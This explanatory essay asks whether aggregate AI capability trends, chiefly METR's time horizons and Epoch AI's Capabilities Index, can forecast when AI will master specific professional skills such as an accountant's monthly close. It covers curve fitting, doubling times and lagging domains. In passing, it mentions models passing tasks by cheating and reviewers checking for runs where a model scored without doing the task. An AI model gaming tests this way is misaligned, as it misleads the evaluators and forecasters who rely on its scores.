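# Whether Aggregate AI Capability Trends Can Forecast Progress on Specific Professional Skills

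## What the headline trends measure and what forecasters infer from them

Aggregate measures of AI capability combine the results of many tests into one score. The best models' scores have risen fairly smoothly for several years, and forecasters extend these trends to estimate when AI systems will reach some higher level of ability. Many people now use the same trends as a guide to particular professions such as accounting, radiology or law. Applying a general trend to one profession requires several further assumptions, which researchers can test separately.

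To close a company's books at the end of each month, an accountant matches the ledger against the bank statements, records expenses whose invoices have not yet arrived, spreads the cost of equipment over its working life, asks colleagues about odd-looking balances, and produces accounts that a manager will sign. If a leading measure of AI progress doubles every few months, when will an AI system be able to do this work?

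### The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. Tracking long-run progress therefore requires a scale that outlasts any single benchmark, and most discussion focuses on two such scales.

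One headline measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which a model succeeds with a stated probability (50% unless another figure is given). *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, explains that the hours describe how hard the task is, not how long the model works. Models usually finish several times faster than people do. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks, and times them. It then runs each AI system on the same tasks several times. According to METR (2026), the suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. The doubling time is how many months the time horizon of the best models takes to double. METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was about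 seven months, and later estimates are shorter.

The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and none involve accounting. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Even within this suite, how long a task takes people is only a loose guide to how hard it is for a model. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

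The other scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merged 41 benchmarks as of June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It borrows a technique from educational testing, item response theory, which compares students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

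Here $C$ is the model's capability (its ECI), $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha$ is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores change with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The fit estimates all three together, using only the scores.

A forecast of a specific skill depends heavily on the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of identical difficulty: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, with a slope of 0.21. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, that would take two and a half years on WeirdML and about eleven months on ARC-AGI. Even with a perfect forecast of the index, someone forecasting accounting skill would still need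 to know the difficulty and slope of a good accounting test.

Epoch AI got that rate of 14 points a year by fitting a line to the record-setting models since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). Non-reasoning models had advanced by 6 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 in November 2026, up from the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Extending the fitted line to that week gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval of about 164 to 174. The new record is a single data point at the top edge of that interval.

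The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and no score corresponds to a competent accountant's skill. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, a gain of 14 points a year means the horizon doubles about every four months.

Epoch AI also describes the ECI as a measure of broad ability "rather than performance on specific skills", and compares it to an IQ test. It does publish narrower versions for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which show that a model can be stronger in one field than another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put that model at 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, when its general score was 166. The narrower scores cannot show whether different fields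 improve at the same pace, because the method scales each of them to the level of the general index, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains.

### From a curve to a date

Suppose, for illustration, that the monthly close takes the accountant 40 hours, the best model's time horizon is 10 hours, and the horizon doubles every four months. Going from 10 to 40 hours takes two doublings, so the simplest forecast is eight months.

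Published forecasts use similar reasoning, though with more care and usually for different targets. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecaster's commentary on METR's 2026 update, takes growth of about tenfold a year as suggesting a median of three years to artificial general intelligence, but expects the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, uses its combined scale to make simple forecasts of future capabilities. One of the forecasts in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, extends the time-horizon trend to estimate when AI will match the best engineers at coding, which is in the domain that METR tests, unlike an accountant's work.

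The eight-month figure has problems even apart from the question of domain. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. This is because the suite has few tasks hard enough for the newest models, as METR (2026) had already noted in January. A 40-hour target is well beyond the range the suite can measure reliably.

It is also unclear whether 40 hours is the right length to use. METR counts work as a single task only if it is a coherent unit that nobody could trivially split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. If the company has 30 bank accounts (again illustrative), reconciling them is a short task done 30 times, but explaining why profit fell depends on nearly all the earlier work. Depending on how one divides the close, its length could be anything from minutes to the full 40 hours, and the forecast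 date changes accordingly.

### Tasks, professional skills and jobs

A task is a unit of work with a recognisable result, such as a reconciled bank account. A professional skill is the ability to do a defined part of an occupation to the standard its practitioners must meet. An occupation combines these skills with the responsibilities that come with them, including answering for mistakes.

The forecast "AI will be able to do accounting" can mean three things. It can mean that an AI system can do a task, such as reconciling an account when given a complete ledger and a clean statement. It can mean that the system can meet the profession's standard, so that a finance manager would sign the accounts it produces, month after month, without redoing the work. Or it can mean that companies will employ fewer accountants. Employment also depends on wages, demand, regulation and how firms reorganise,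 so someone could forecast ability correctly and still be badly wrong about jobs. The evidence on capability trends bears mainly on the first two meanings.

Epoch AI's tests of models on its own staff's work show, on a small scale, that models with the highest aggregate scores can still fall short of an employer's standard. In the first round, summarised by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models each attempted 11 tasks, from graphic design to designing experiments. Each model had about the context that a new hire would get and one attempt per task. The leading models did well on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis but fell short on tasks that called for broader judgment, and none reliably met the organisation's quality standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer models and found the same result for all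 six, including the two at the top of the ECI. This evidence is narrow because it comes from 11 tasks at one research organisation, none of which involved a ledger.

### The chain of inference

A forecast that runs from an aggregate trend to a professional skill, and from there to a job, depends on five claims.

1. The trend continues. The time horizon or the index keeps rising at roughly its recent rate until the forecast date. The rate has changed before: the ECI's more than doubled with the arrival of reasoning models.
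2. The trend holds in the target domain. A domain is a kind of work whose tasks draw on similar abilities, such as software, computer use or driving. Accounting would have to improve at about the pace of the tested domains, or the forecaster would have to know by how much it differs.
3. Test success carries over to real work. A test supplies a complete ledger and clear instructions. In a company, the missing invoice may be in the inbox of someone on holiday.
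4. The tested tasks represent the occupation. Forecasters often take their list of an occupation's tasks from O\*NET, the US government database that describes occupations, and match benchmarks to it. A match that covers the bank reconciliations and misses the conversations with the warehouse manager would flatter the AI system.
5. The tasks add up to the job. A system that can do every step separately must also do them in order, notice when an early error has spoiled a later figure, and cope with a month that does not look like the previous one.

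Uncertainty accumulates along a chain like this. For illustration, if the five claims were independent and each had an 80% chance of holding, all five would hold with probability $0.8^5$, or about 33%.

In practice, weakness in one skill will often delay a forecast milestone rather than prevent it, and the length of the delay depends on whether the skill starts behind or improves more slowly. If the time horizon in accounting is an eighth of the horizon in software but both double every four months, accounting stays three doublings, or one year, behind. If accounting instead starts level with software but doubles every eight months, the delay grows as the target horizon gets longer. Going from 10 to 40 hours takes 16 months instead of eight, and going from 10 to 160 hours takes 32 months instead of 16. The forecast can also be too late, if developers put unusual effort into accounting and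 it improves faster than the aggregate.

### Why use the aggregate at all

The best argument for forecasting from aggregate trends is that general-purpose models tend to improve at many things together. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models tested on them and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 within a category, such as mathematics or coding, and nearly as high between categories, at 0.68. A forecaster with no accounting data could reasonably infer that a model which beats its predecessors at other tasks will probably beat them at accounting too.

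Epoch AI cautions that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark, which inflates the correlations. This is only partly a problem for forecasters, since they rely on steady improvement over time. A bigger problem is that rank correlation ignores pace. Two benchmarks could put every model in the same order while scores on one rose ten times as fast.

The more practical reason is that data are scarce. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models rests on only 13 record-setting models. A benchmark for one profession may have scores for only a few of those models, and it may saturate soon after it has enough scores to show a trend. Without the aggregate trend, a forecaster may have almost nothing to extrapolate.

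By contrast, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) argues that benchmarks have been of limited use for predicting performance on new tasks, because results transfer poorly across diverse tasks. It proposes rating what each task demands and building a profile of each model's abilities, rather than a single number.

A 2025 Epoch AI essay used chess to illustrate why time horizons measured in one domain may not carry over to others. If researchers had measured horizons on chess, the same method would have given programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. The conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative, but those programs could not have closed a company's books. Ordinary office work also lagged behind software. In early 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour on software tasks, but the top system passed only a little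 over 40% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use whose tasks take people a median of about 112 seconds. Epoch AI expected models to close most of that gap within the year, so a domain that lags badly may still catch up quickly.

The essay also points to reliability and context. The one-hour horizon of early 2025 shrank to about 15 minutes when the required success rate rose from 50% to 80%, and a finance manager would want better than 80%. Writing an email takes a person minutes, yet people still write their own, largely because an AI system lacks information about what they discussed last week or what they want. A monthly close depends heavily on this kind of information.

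Much of the disagreement is about why benchmark scores rise together. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) gives two possible explanations. One is an underlying general ability, akin to IQ in people, that raises scores in every domain. The other is that AI companies work on many domains separately, perhaps by buying training data for each, and make sure that every release improves on all of them. If there is a general ability, accounting skill should improve with the rest whether or not anyone works on it. If the gains come from separate efforts, accounting skill improves when a company decides that it is worth the expense, and trends in software and mathematics scores are little help in predicting when that will be.

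Epoch AI leaves the question open and notes that it is least clear how far training generalises to work whose results are hard to check. An accountant's monthly close includes plenty of such work. Reconciling a bank account is a verifiable task because software can check the result quickly and automatically, but an accountant who estimates how much of a customer's overdue debt the company will collect may wait a year to learn whether she was right.

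## How a time horizon is calculated and extended into the future

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR calculates a time horizon. METR collects tasks, times people on them, runs each AI model on them repeatedly, fits a curve, and follows the results over time. It has since enlarged the task suite and fixed a mistake in the curve fitting, but the steps are the same.

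### Timing people and running models

The first suite had 170 tasks, of which 66 were small steps in a developer's day that take one to 30 seconds, such as spotting which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people from one minute to 30 hours, and seven were eight-hour machine-learning projects from the benchmark RE-Bench. The tasks include fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes people nine minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, which takes eight hours. METR expanded the suite to 228 tasks in its January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, and removed or rewrote tasks that had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or that a model could easily pass by cheating.

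METR gives the people it times the same instructions and tools as the AI models. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. They used the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length. For example, if three people succeeded in one, two and four hours, the task would count as two hours long, while the ordinary average would be two hours and 20 minutes. For 21 tasks without a usable timing, a researcher estimated the length.

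Each AI model then works through the tasks with a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and read the results. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times per task, and METR now does six runs. Some tasks are scored on a sliding scale, and METR converts those scores to a pass or fail using a threshold that represents human performance. On RE-Bench, the threshold is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also check for runs in which the model got the score without doing the task. METR weights each task by one over the square root of the size of its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts four times as much as a standalone task, instead of 16 times.

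### The success curve

For each AI model, METR fits a curve that links the length of a task to the chance of success:

$$\text{success probability} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a human, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ is the difficulty slope. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half. Each doubling of $t$ multiplies the odds of success by $e^{-\beta}$, so the odds fall faster when $\beta$ is larger. METR picks the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

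This curve has the same shape as the one Epoch AI uses for its index, with $\log_2 h$ in place of capability and $\log_2 t$ in place of difficulty. Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from AI scores, whereas METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it, which allows METR to express ability in hours.

Take a model with a horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 0.6 (illustrative). A two-hour task is $\log_2(10/2) = 2.32$ doublings shorter than the horizon. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 1.39, and $1/(1 + e^{-1.39})$ is about 80%. The same sum for other lengths gives:

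| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 88% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 5 hours | 65% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon is therefore about two hours, a fifth of the 50% horizon. That is typical of the models in the 2025 paper, whose 80% horizons were a sixth to a quarter as long as their 50% horizons. The two horizons grew at nearly the same pace, doubling every 204 and 207 days.

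If this curve described accounting, the system would get a two-hour reconciliation wrong about one time in five. According to METR's January 2026 note on the limits of the method, some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. The formula gives the same model a 98% horizon of just under seven minutes, but that figure is unreliable because it comes from the far end of the curve, where the data are thinnest. Measuring a 99% horizon directly would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with faults in well under 1% of them. If broken tasks made a model fail 2% of the time, its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

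### From horizons to a doubling time

The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date. The horizons range from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for its o3 (2025), so the vertical axis is logarithmic. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, and the line's slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

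METR trusts the slope of this trend more than the horizon of any single model. All the models face the same tasks, so an unusually hard set lowers every horizon and moves the whole line down without changing its slope much. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic trends on the data up to March 2025, but both fitted much worse than a straight line on a logarithmic scale. It rejected an S-shaped curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing, so tiny changes in the measurements would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

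Extending the line takes one formula:

$$\text{months needed} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{target horizon}}{\text{current horizon}}\right)$$

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. A time horizon of 40 hours has to double $\log_2(167/40) = 2.06$ times to reach that length. This takes about 7 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and about 14 months if it doubles every seven months.

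The starting point and both doubling times come from METR's results. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks far longer than any in the earlier suite, as well as open-ended tasks that call for judgment, on which the models were weaker. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Starting from November 2026, the horizon would reach one month by mid-2027 at the faster pace and in early 2028 at the slower one. Kwa and colleagues had expected it to do so between mid-2028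 and mid-2031.

The published doubling times differ for two reasons, the tasks in the suite and the models on the plot:

| Models on the plot | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original suite | 207 days |
| 2019 to 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1 (original suite for the oldest models) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | Original suite | 165 days |
| Since 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days |
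| Since 2024 | Original suite | 109 days |
| Since 2024 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days |
| November 2026 update | Longer tasks added | About 3.6 months (110 days) |

The estimated doubling time depends on the choice of tasks, but it depends more on whether older models are included. The new suite cut the time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which steepened the trend line. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate benchmark of fixes to real open-source code, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. On the new suite, the doubling time is 196 days if the line starts in 2019 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. The seven-month figure still describes the whole period since 2019, but forecasting with it assumes that the recent pace will not last.

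*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast from January 2026 that now looks too low. The best measured horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who now works at METR, raised that to a median of 24 to allow for a possible speed-up, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. In early March, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. By November, GPT-6 Astra's was roughly 40, though on a different task suite.

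The line could also bend upwards. METR's January note mentions an argument that an AI system with fully general ability would have an infinite horizon, in which case horizons must eventually grow faster than any exponential. There is very little data on how soon this would start. In one forecasting model, changing only the parameter that governs this moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

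### What weakens the number, even for software

Most of the difficulty in estimating time horizons comes from the longest tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR timed people on only five of them, and none is longer than 30 hours. If a model passes most of these tasks, the results do little to constrain its fitted curve. Cotra reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6.

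A few tasks can change a time horizon estimate substantially. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculated the horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to a little over seven. Its lead on the public tasks came almost entirely from four RE-Bench projects, on which it succeeded 86% to 100% of the time, compared with 0% to 50% for its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them. METR's best guess is that the model is good at this kind of optimisation problem, and that with so few long tasks this was enough to shift its overall estimate.

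The shape of the curve also distorts the horizons. The formula predicts that a strong model will almost certainly pass a task that takes a person one minute, but AI models do occasionally fail such tasks. A few of these failures make the fitted slope shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR tested this by refitting the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In March 2026, METR corrected a similar mistake, a leftover penalty in the fitting procedure that had made every slope slightly too shallow and inflated recent 50% horizons by as much as a quarter.

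The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The most extreme values in noisy data are usually exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels, which makes the models that pass them look better than they are. A rough correction lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, but METR could not rule out anything from no effect to a 60% reduction for leading models.

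Errors in the human times affect the doubling time much less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Forecasting a date requires the horizon as well as the doubling time, so these errors still matter. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which moves the date by about four months at the fast pace and more than eight at the slow one.

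The doubling time is reliable only if errors in the human task times are about the same for short and long tasks. According to METR's January note, most long tasks have no human timings, so a consistent bias in estimating those times could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler adds that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, but the public data cannot show whether it did. The longer tasks in the November update have the same problem because, as Faisal notes, their human times are also mostly estimates. If, for illustration, the estimates for week-long tasks were twice the true times, GPT-6 Astra's actual horizon would be 20 hours, and the line leading up to it would be too steep.

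Anyone converting a job into METR's hours also has to estimate how long it would take a capable newcomer. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's programming tasks to outside contractors, who took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI models' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times and were worse than those predicted from the maintainers' times. The accountant's 40 hours assume someone who already knows the company, and a temporary replacement might need 80 (again illustrative). The monthly close would then be an 80-hour task on METR's scale, one doubling further away than the 40-hour estimate implied.

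Finally, none of the tasks in the original suite involves going back and forth with another person, although most projects that take people months depend on it. In its January note, METR asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI system could do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or with none. No task in the suite can settle this. METR also mostly writes tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage within a year or two, and AI companies can train on any task that a program can grade. Both may make the tasks unrepresentative, and the training probably inflates the models' scores. However, Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for "messiness", such as changing conditions or unclear goals, and found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar pace on messier and less messy ones.

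In its January note, METR stands by the rate of improvement on software and research tasks, but not by the exact horizon of any one model. It also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work AI can take over. A system that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

### Whether human time measures difficulty

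METR's formula also assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. Going from a three-minute task to a 30-minute task would then add as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to five hours, since both are tenfold increases. In October 2026, two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian, tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

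They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve:

$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $\alpha$ is the AI model's ability, and $f$ converts human time into difficulty. The function $f$ can curve in any way as long as it never decreases, and both $f$ and $\beta$ are the same for every AI model. If $f$ is a straight line, the formula becomes a version of METR's with one slope for all models. METR had found in March that this version predicted unseen tasks best, and Nguyen and Fithian used it as their benchmark.

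A second, fuller version lets each task's difficulty vary around the curve and allows for similarity between tasks in the same family. It also drops the assumption that repeated runs are independent. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all passes or all failures. In METR's data, 83% are. Running a model eight times on the same task therefore gives much less information than running it on eight different tasks.

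To check that the extra flexibility was not fitting noise, they split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group with curves fitted to the other four. Both versions beat the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures, but most of the gain came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the study's estimates of recent horizons are close to METR's.

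The fitted curve is close to straight over most of its range but almost flat between two and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are barely harder for AI models. Moving from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although the two increases look the same on METR's chart. Part of the apparent progress during the period when horizons grew from three to 30 minutes came from crossing this flat section.

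Across the whole task suite, the time a task takes humans is a good predictor of whether AI models fail it. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. The formula does not produce that growth, because release dates are not used to fit the success curves. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities $\alpha$ alone, rescaled to METR's axis, they got almost exactly METR's published chart, with an $R^2$ of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). Their own time horizons matched it less well. METR's chart therefore seems to be a very good record of general ability at these software tasks, even where its values in hours are somewhat off.

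That matters because a forecast needs the horizon in hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the nearly straight relationship between difficulty and human time should hold for tasks longer than those in the suite, and a straight-line fit would not reveal a bend. Suppose, for illustration, that ability keeps growing steadily but difficulty rises twice as fast with each doubling of human time beyond 40 hours. Getting from 40 hours to 167 would then take about 15 months at the fast pace instead of seven. If difficulty levelled off beyond 40 hours instead, the horizon could pass 167 hours within weeks with very little gain in ability. METR added longer tasks the following month, but their human times are mostly estimates, so a bend in the curve would be hard to distinguish from errors in those estimates.

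The study assumes that the tasks represent real work and that human times are comparable across tasks. It tests only whether those times predict what AI models can do, and the result may differ outside software. METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian suggest that human time may not be the best measure of difficulty in robotics.

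## Whether different kinds of task improve at the same rate

Every task in METR's original suite came from software or research engineering, so its smooth trend might hold for AI in general or only for AI that works with code. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, July 2025) estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks, including ones on contest mathematics, science questions, everyday computer use and driving. On most of them, horizons were growing about as fast as in software, but those for computer use started much shorter and those for driving grew much more slowly.

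### Nine benchmarks on one scale

METR ran almost no new experiments. It chose benchmarks on which many leading models already had public scores and for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people. Where scores were broken down by task or difficulty level, it fitted its usual success curve, with an allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Some benchmarks have only an overall percentage score, which is not enough to determine both a horizon and a slope. For those, METR assumed a difficulty slope of 0.6, the average on its software suite, and found the horizon at which the curve predicts the observed score. On the software suite, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of those from the full method, and usually within 25%.

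The human times are less reliable. Thomas Kwa, one of the researchers, timed himself on problems from the MATH dataset (he got 24 of 28 right) and estimated the times for programming-contest problems from his own practice for job interviews. For OSWorld, the computer-use benchmark, METR divided the length of the recorded demonstrations by 72%, the success rate of the people who tried the tasks, so a two-minute demonstration counts as about 2.8 minutes.

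METR calculated the time horizon for driving separately. A tracking website collects reports of how far Teslas go before the driver takes over, and METR converted those distances into time by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If takeovers happen at random, at a constant rate, the 50% horizon (the length of drive a car has an even chance of completing without one) is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ times the average time between takeovers. If drivers took over every 100 minutes on average, the 50% horizon would be 69 minutes.

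In mid-2025, the leading models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, contest mathematics and science questions, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. Horizons on Mock AIME, a practice version of an American mathematics competition, doubled about every three months, near the fast end of that range. On the computer-use benchmarks OSWorld and WebArena, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put computer use about two years behind. The horizon of Tesla's driving software doubled 0.6 times a year, or once every 20 months. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any domain.

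METR warns that each individual result is noisy and that the choice of benchmarks probably makes the overall picture look better than it is, because people tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. METR also points out that the nine benchmarks mostly leave out the skills needed in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. None of the nine covers company bookkeeping either.

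### Starting behind and improving slowly

METR's results give realistic numbers for the two ways a domain can lag software. If a domain's horizon is 50 times shorter than software's but doubles just as fast, every four months, the domain reaches any given horizon $4 \times \log_2 50 \approx 23$ months after software does, whether that horizon is a day of work or a month.

A difference in rate can cost far more. Going from a one-hour horizon to 40 hours takes 5.3 doublings. That is about 21 months at four months per doubling and about 106 months, nearly nine years, at 20. The table gives the months each kind of domain needs if software starts with a one-hour horizon:

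| Target horizon | Software, doubling every 4 months | 50 times behind, doubling every 4 months | Level with software, doubling every 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 12 | 35 | 60 |
| 40 hours | 21 | 44 | 106 |
| 167 hours | 30 | 52 | 148 |

The slowly improving domain takes longer than the domain that is 50 times behind to reach any target beyond about three hours, even though the slower one looks much better on the day of the measurement.

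The rate is also harder to measure than the level. One careful test of the latest model gives a rough level for accounting, but estimating a rate requires comparable scores from models released over a long period. For example, if accounting horizons actually doubled three times in a year, and a forecaster measured one model at the start of the year and one at the end, each to within a factor of two, the measured growth could be anywhere from one to five doublings, giving a doubling time between 2.4 and 12 months.

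### Computer use and driving after 2025

Models have since left little room for improvement on the original OSWorld. The best system scored 42.5% in early 2025. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official table for a revised version of the test, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86% and the top agent at 90.2%. People scored 72% on the original.

The successor benchmark, OSWorld 2.0, is much harder. Its 108 workflows, such as submitting a reimbursement claim in an expenses system, take people a median of 1.6 hours. Steel.dev's leaderboard of published results lists both a partial score, the share of checkpoints an agent reaches, and a strict score, the share of tasks it completes in full. OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task. The best strict scores are 32% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 41.7% for Anthropic's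 Claude Fable 5.1, though the Claude run used modified tasks and grading. For most office purposes the strict score is the relevant one, because someone still has to finish a partly completed claim.

METR's shortcut can convert these strict scores into rough horizons. With a slope of 0.6, and treating every task as 1.6 hours long, 32% corresponds to about 40 minutes and 41.7% to about 65. The horizon for computer use was about two minutes in early 2025, so it has doubled between four and five times in about a year and a half, or roughly once every four months. Software improved at about the same pace, so the gap has barely changed. The computer-use horizon is still some 40 to 60 times shorter than the roughly 40 hours that GPT-6 Astra reached on METR's suite. This estimate combines two different benchmarks and could easily be off by a factor of two, but it is consistent with computer use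 improving at the same rate as software from a much lower level.

Agents also fail for different reasons now. In the sample of failures examined in the original OSWorld paper, more than 75% involved a misplaced mouse click, and METR took this as a hint that poor tools might explain part of the gap. On OSWorld 2.0, agents lose track of constraints, miss information that arrives halfway through, and guess when they could ask the user, all of which would be serious faults in a temporary accountant.

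Models can also improve very quickly on a single computer-use task. Mantell and Stewart describe a test in which models play the strategy game *Slay the Spire* by clicking on the screen. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, the best model won 20% of games, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

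The driving figure describes Tesla up to mid-2025 and may not represent driving in general. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead, but Waymo had not published the data METR needed. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR could not tell what those claims meant. If Waymo's cars improved at a different pace, the 20-month figure reflects Tesla's engineering choices, which a forecaster could not have predicted from a general trend.

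### When longer tasks are not harder

Comparing rates of improvement across domains requires a common unit, and the time a task takes humans works as one only where longer tasks are harder for models. METR therefore left a benchmark out of its main comparison if, for more than half the models, doubling a task's length cut the odds of success by less than a factor of 1.28 (a difficulty slope below 0.25).

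Video understanding failed the check because accuracy fell only slowly as videos got longer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is not evidence that the model could do 17 hours of work. METR suspected that long stretches of irrelevant footage might explain the result, so it ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions for which annotators had marked the relevant segments. The length of those segments made little or no difference to the model's accuracy.

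METR's explanation is that a longer video does not add steps. A question about an hour-long film may still depend on only two moments in it. Extra steps lower the chance of completing a task, because a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a ten-step task about 60% of the time and a 20-step task about 36% of the time.

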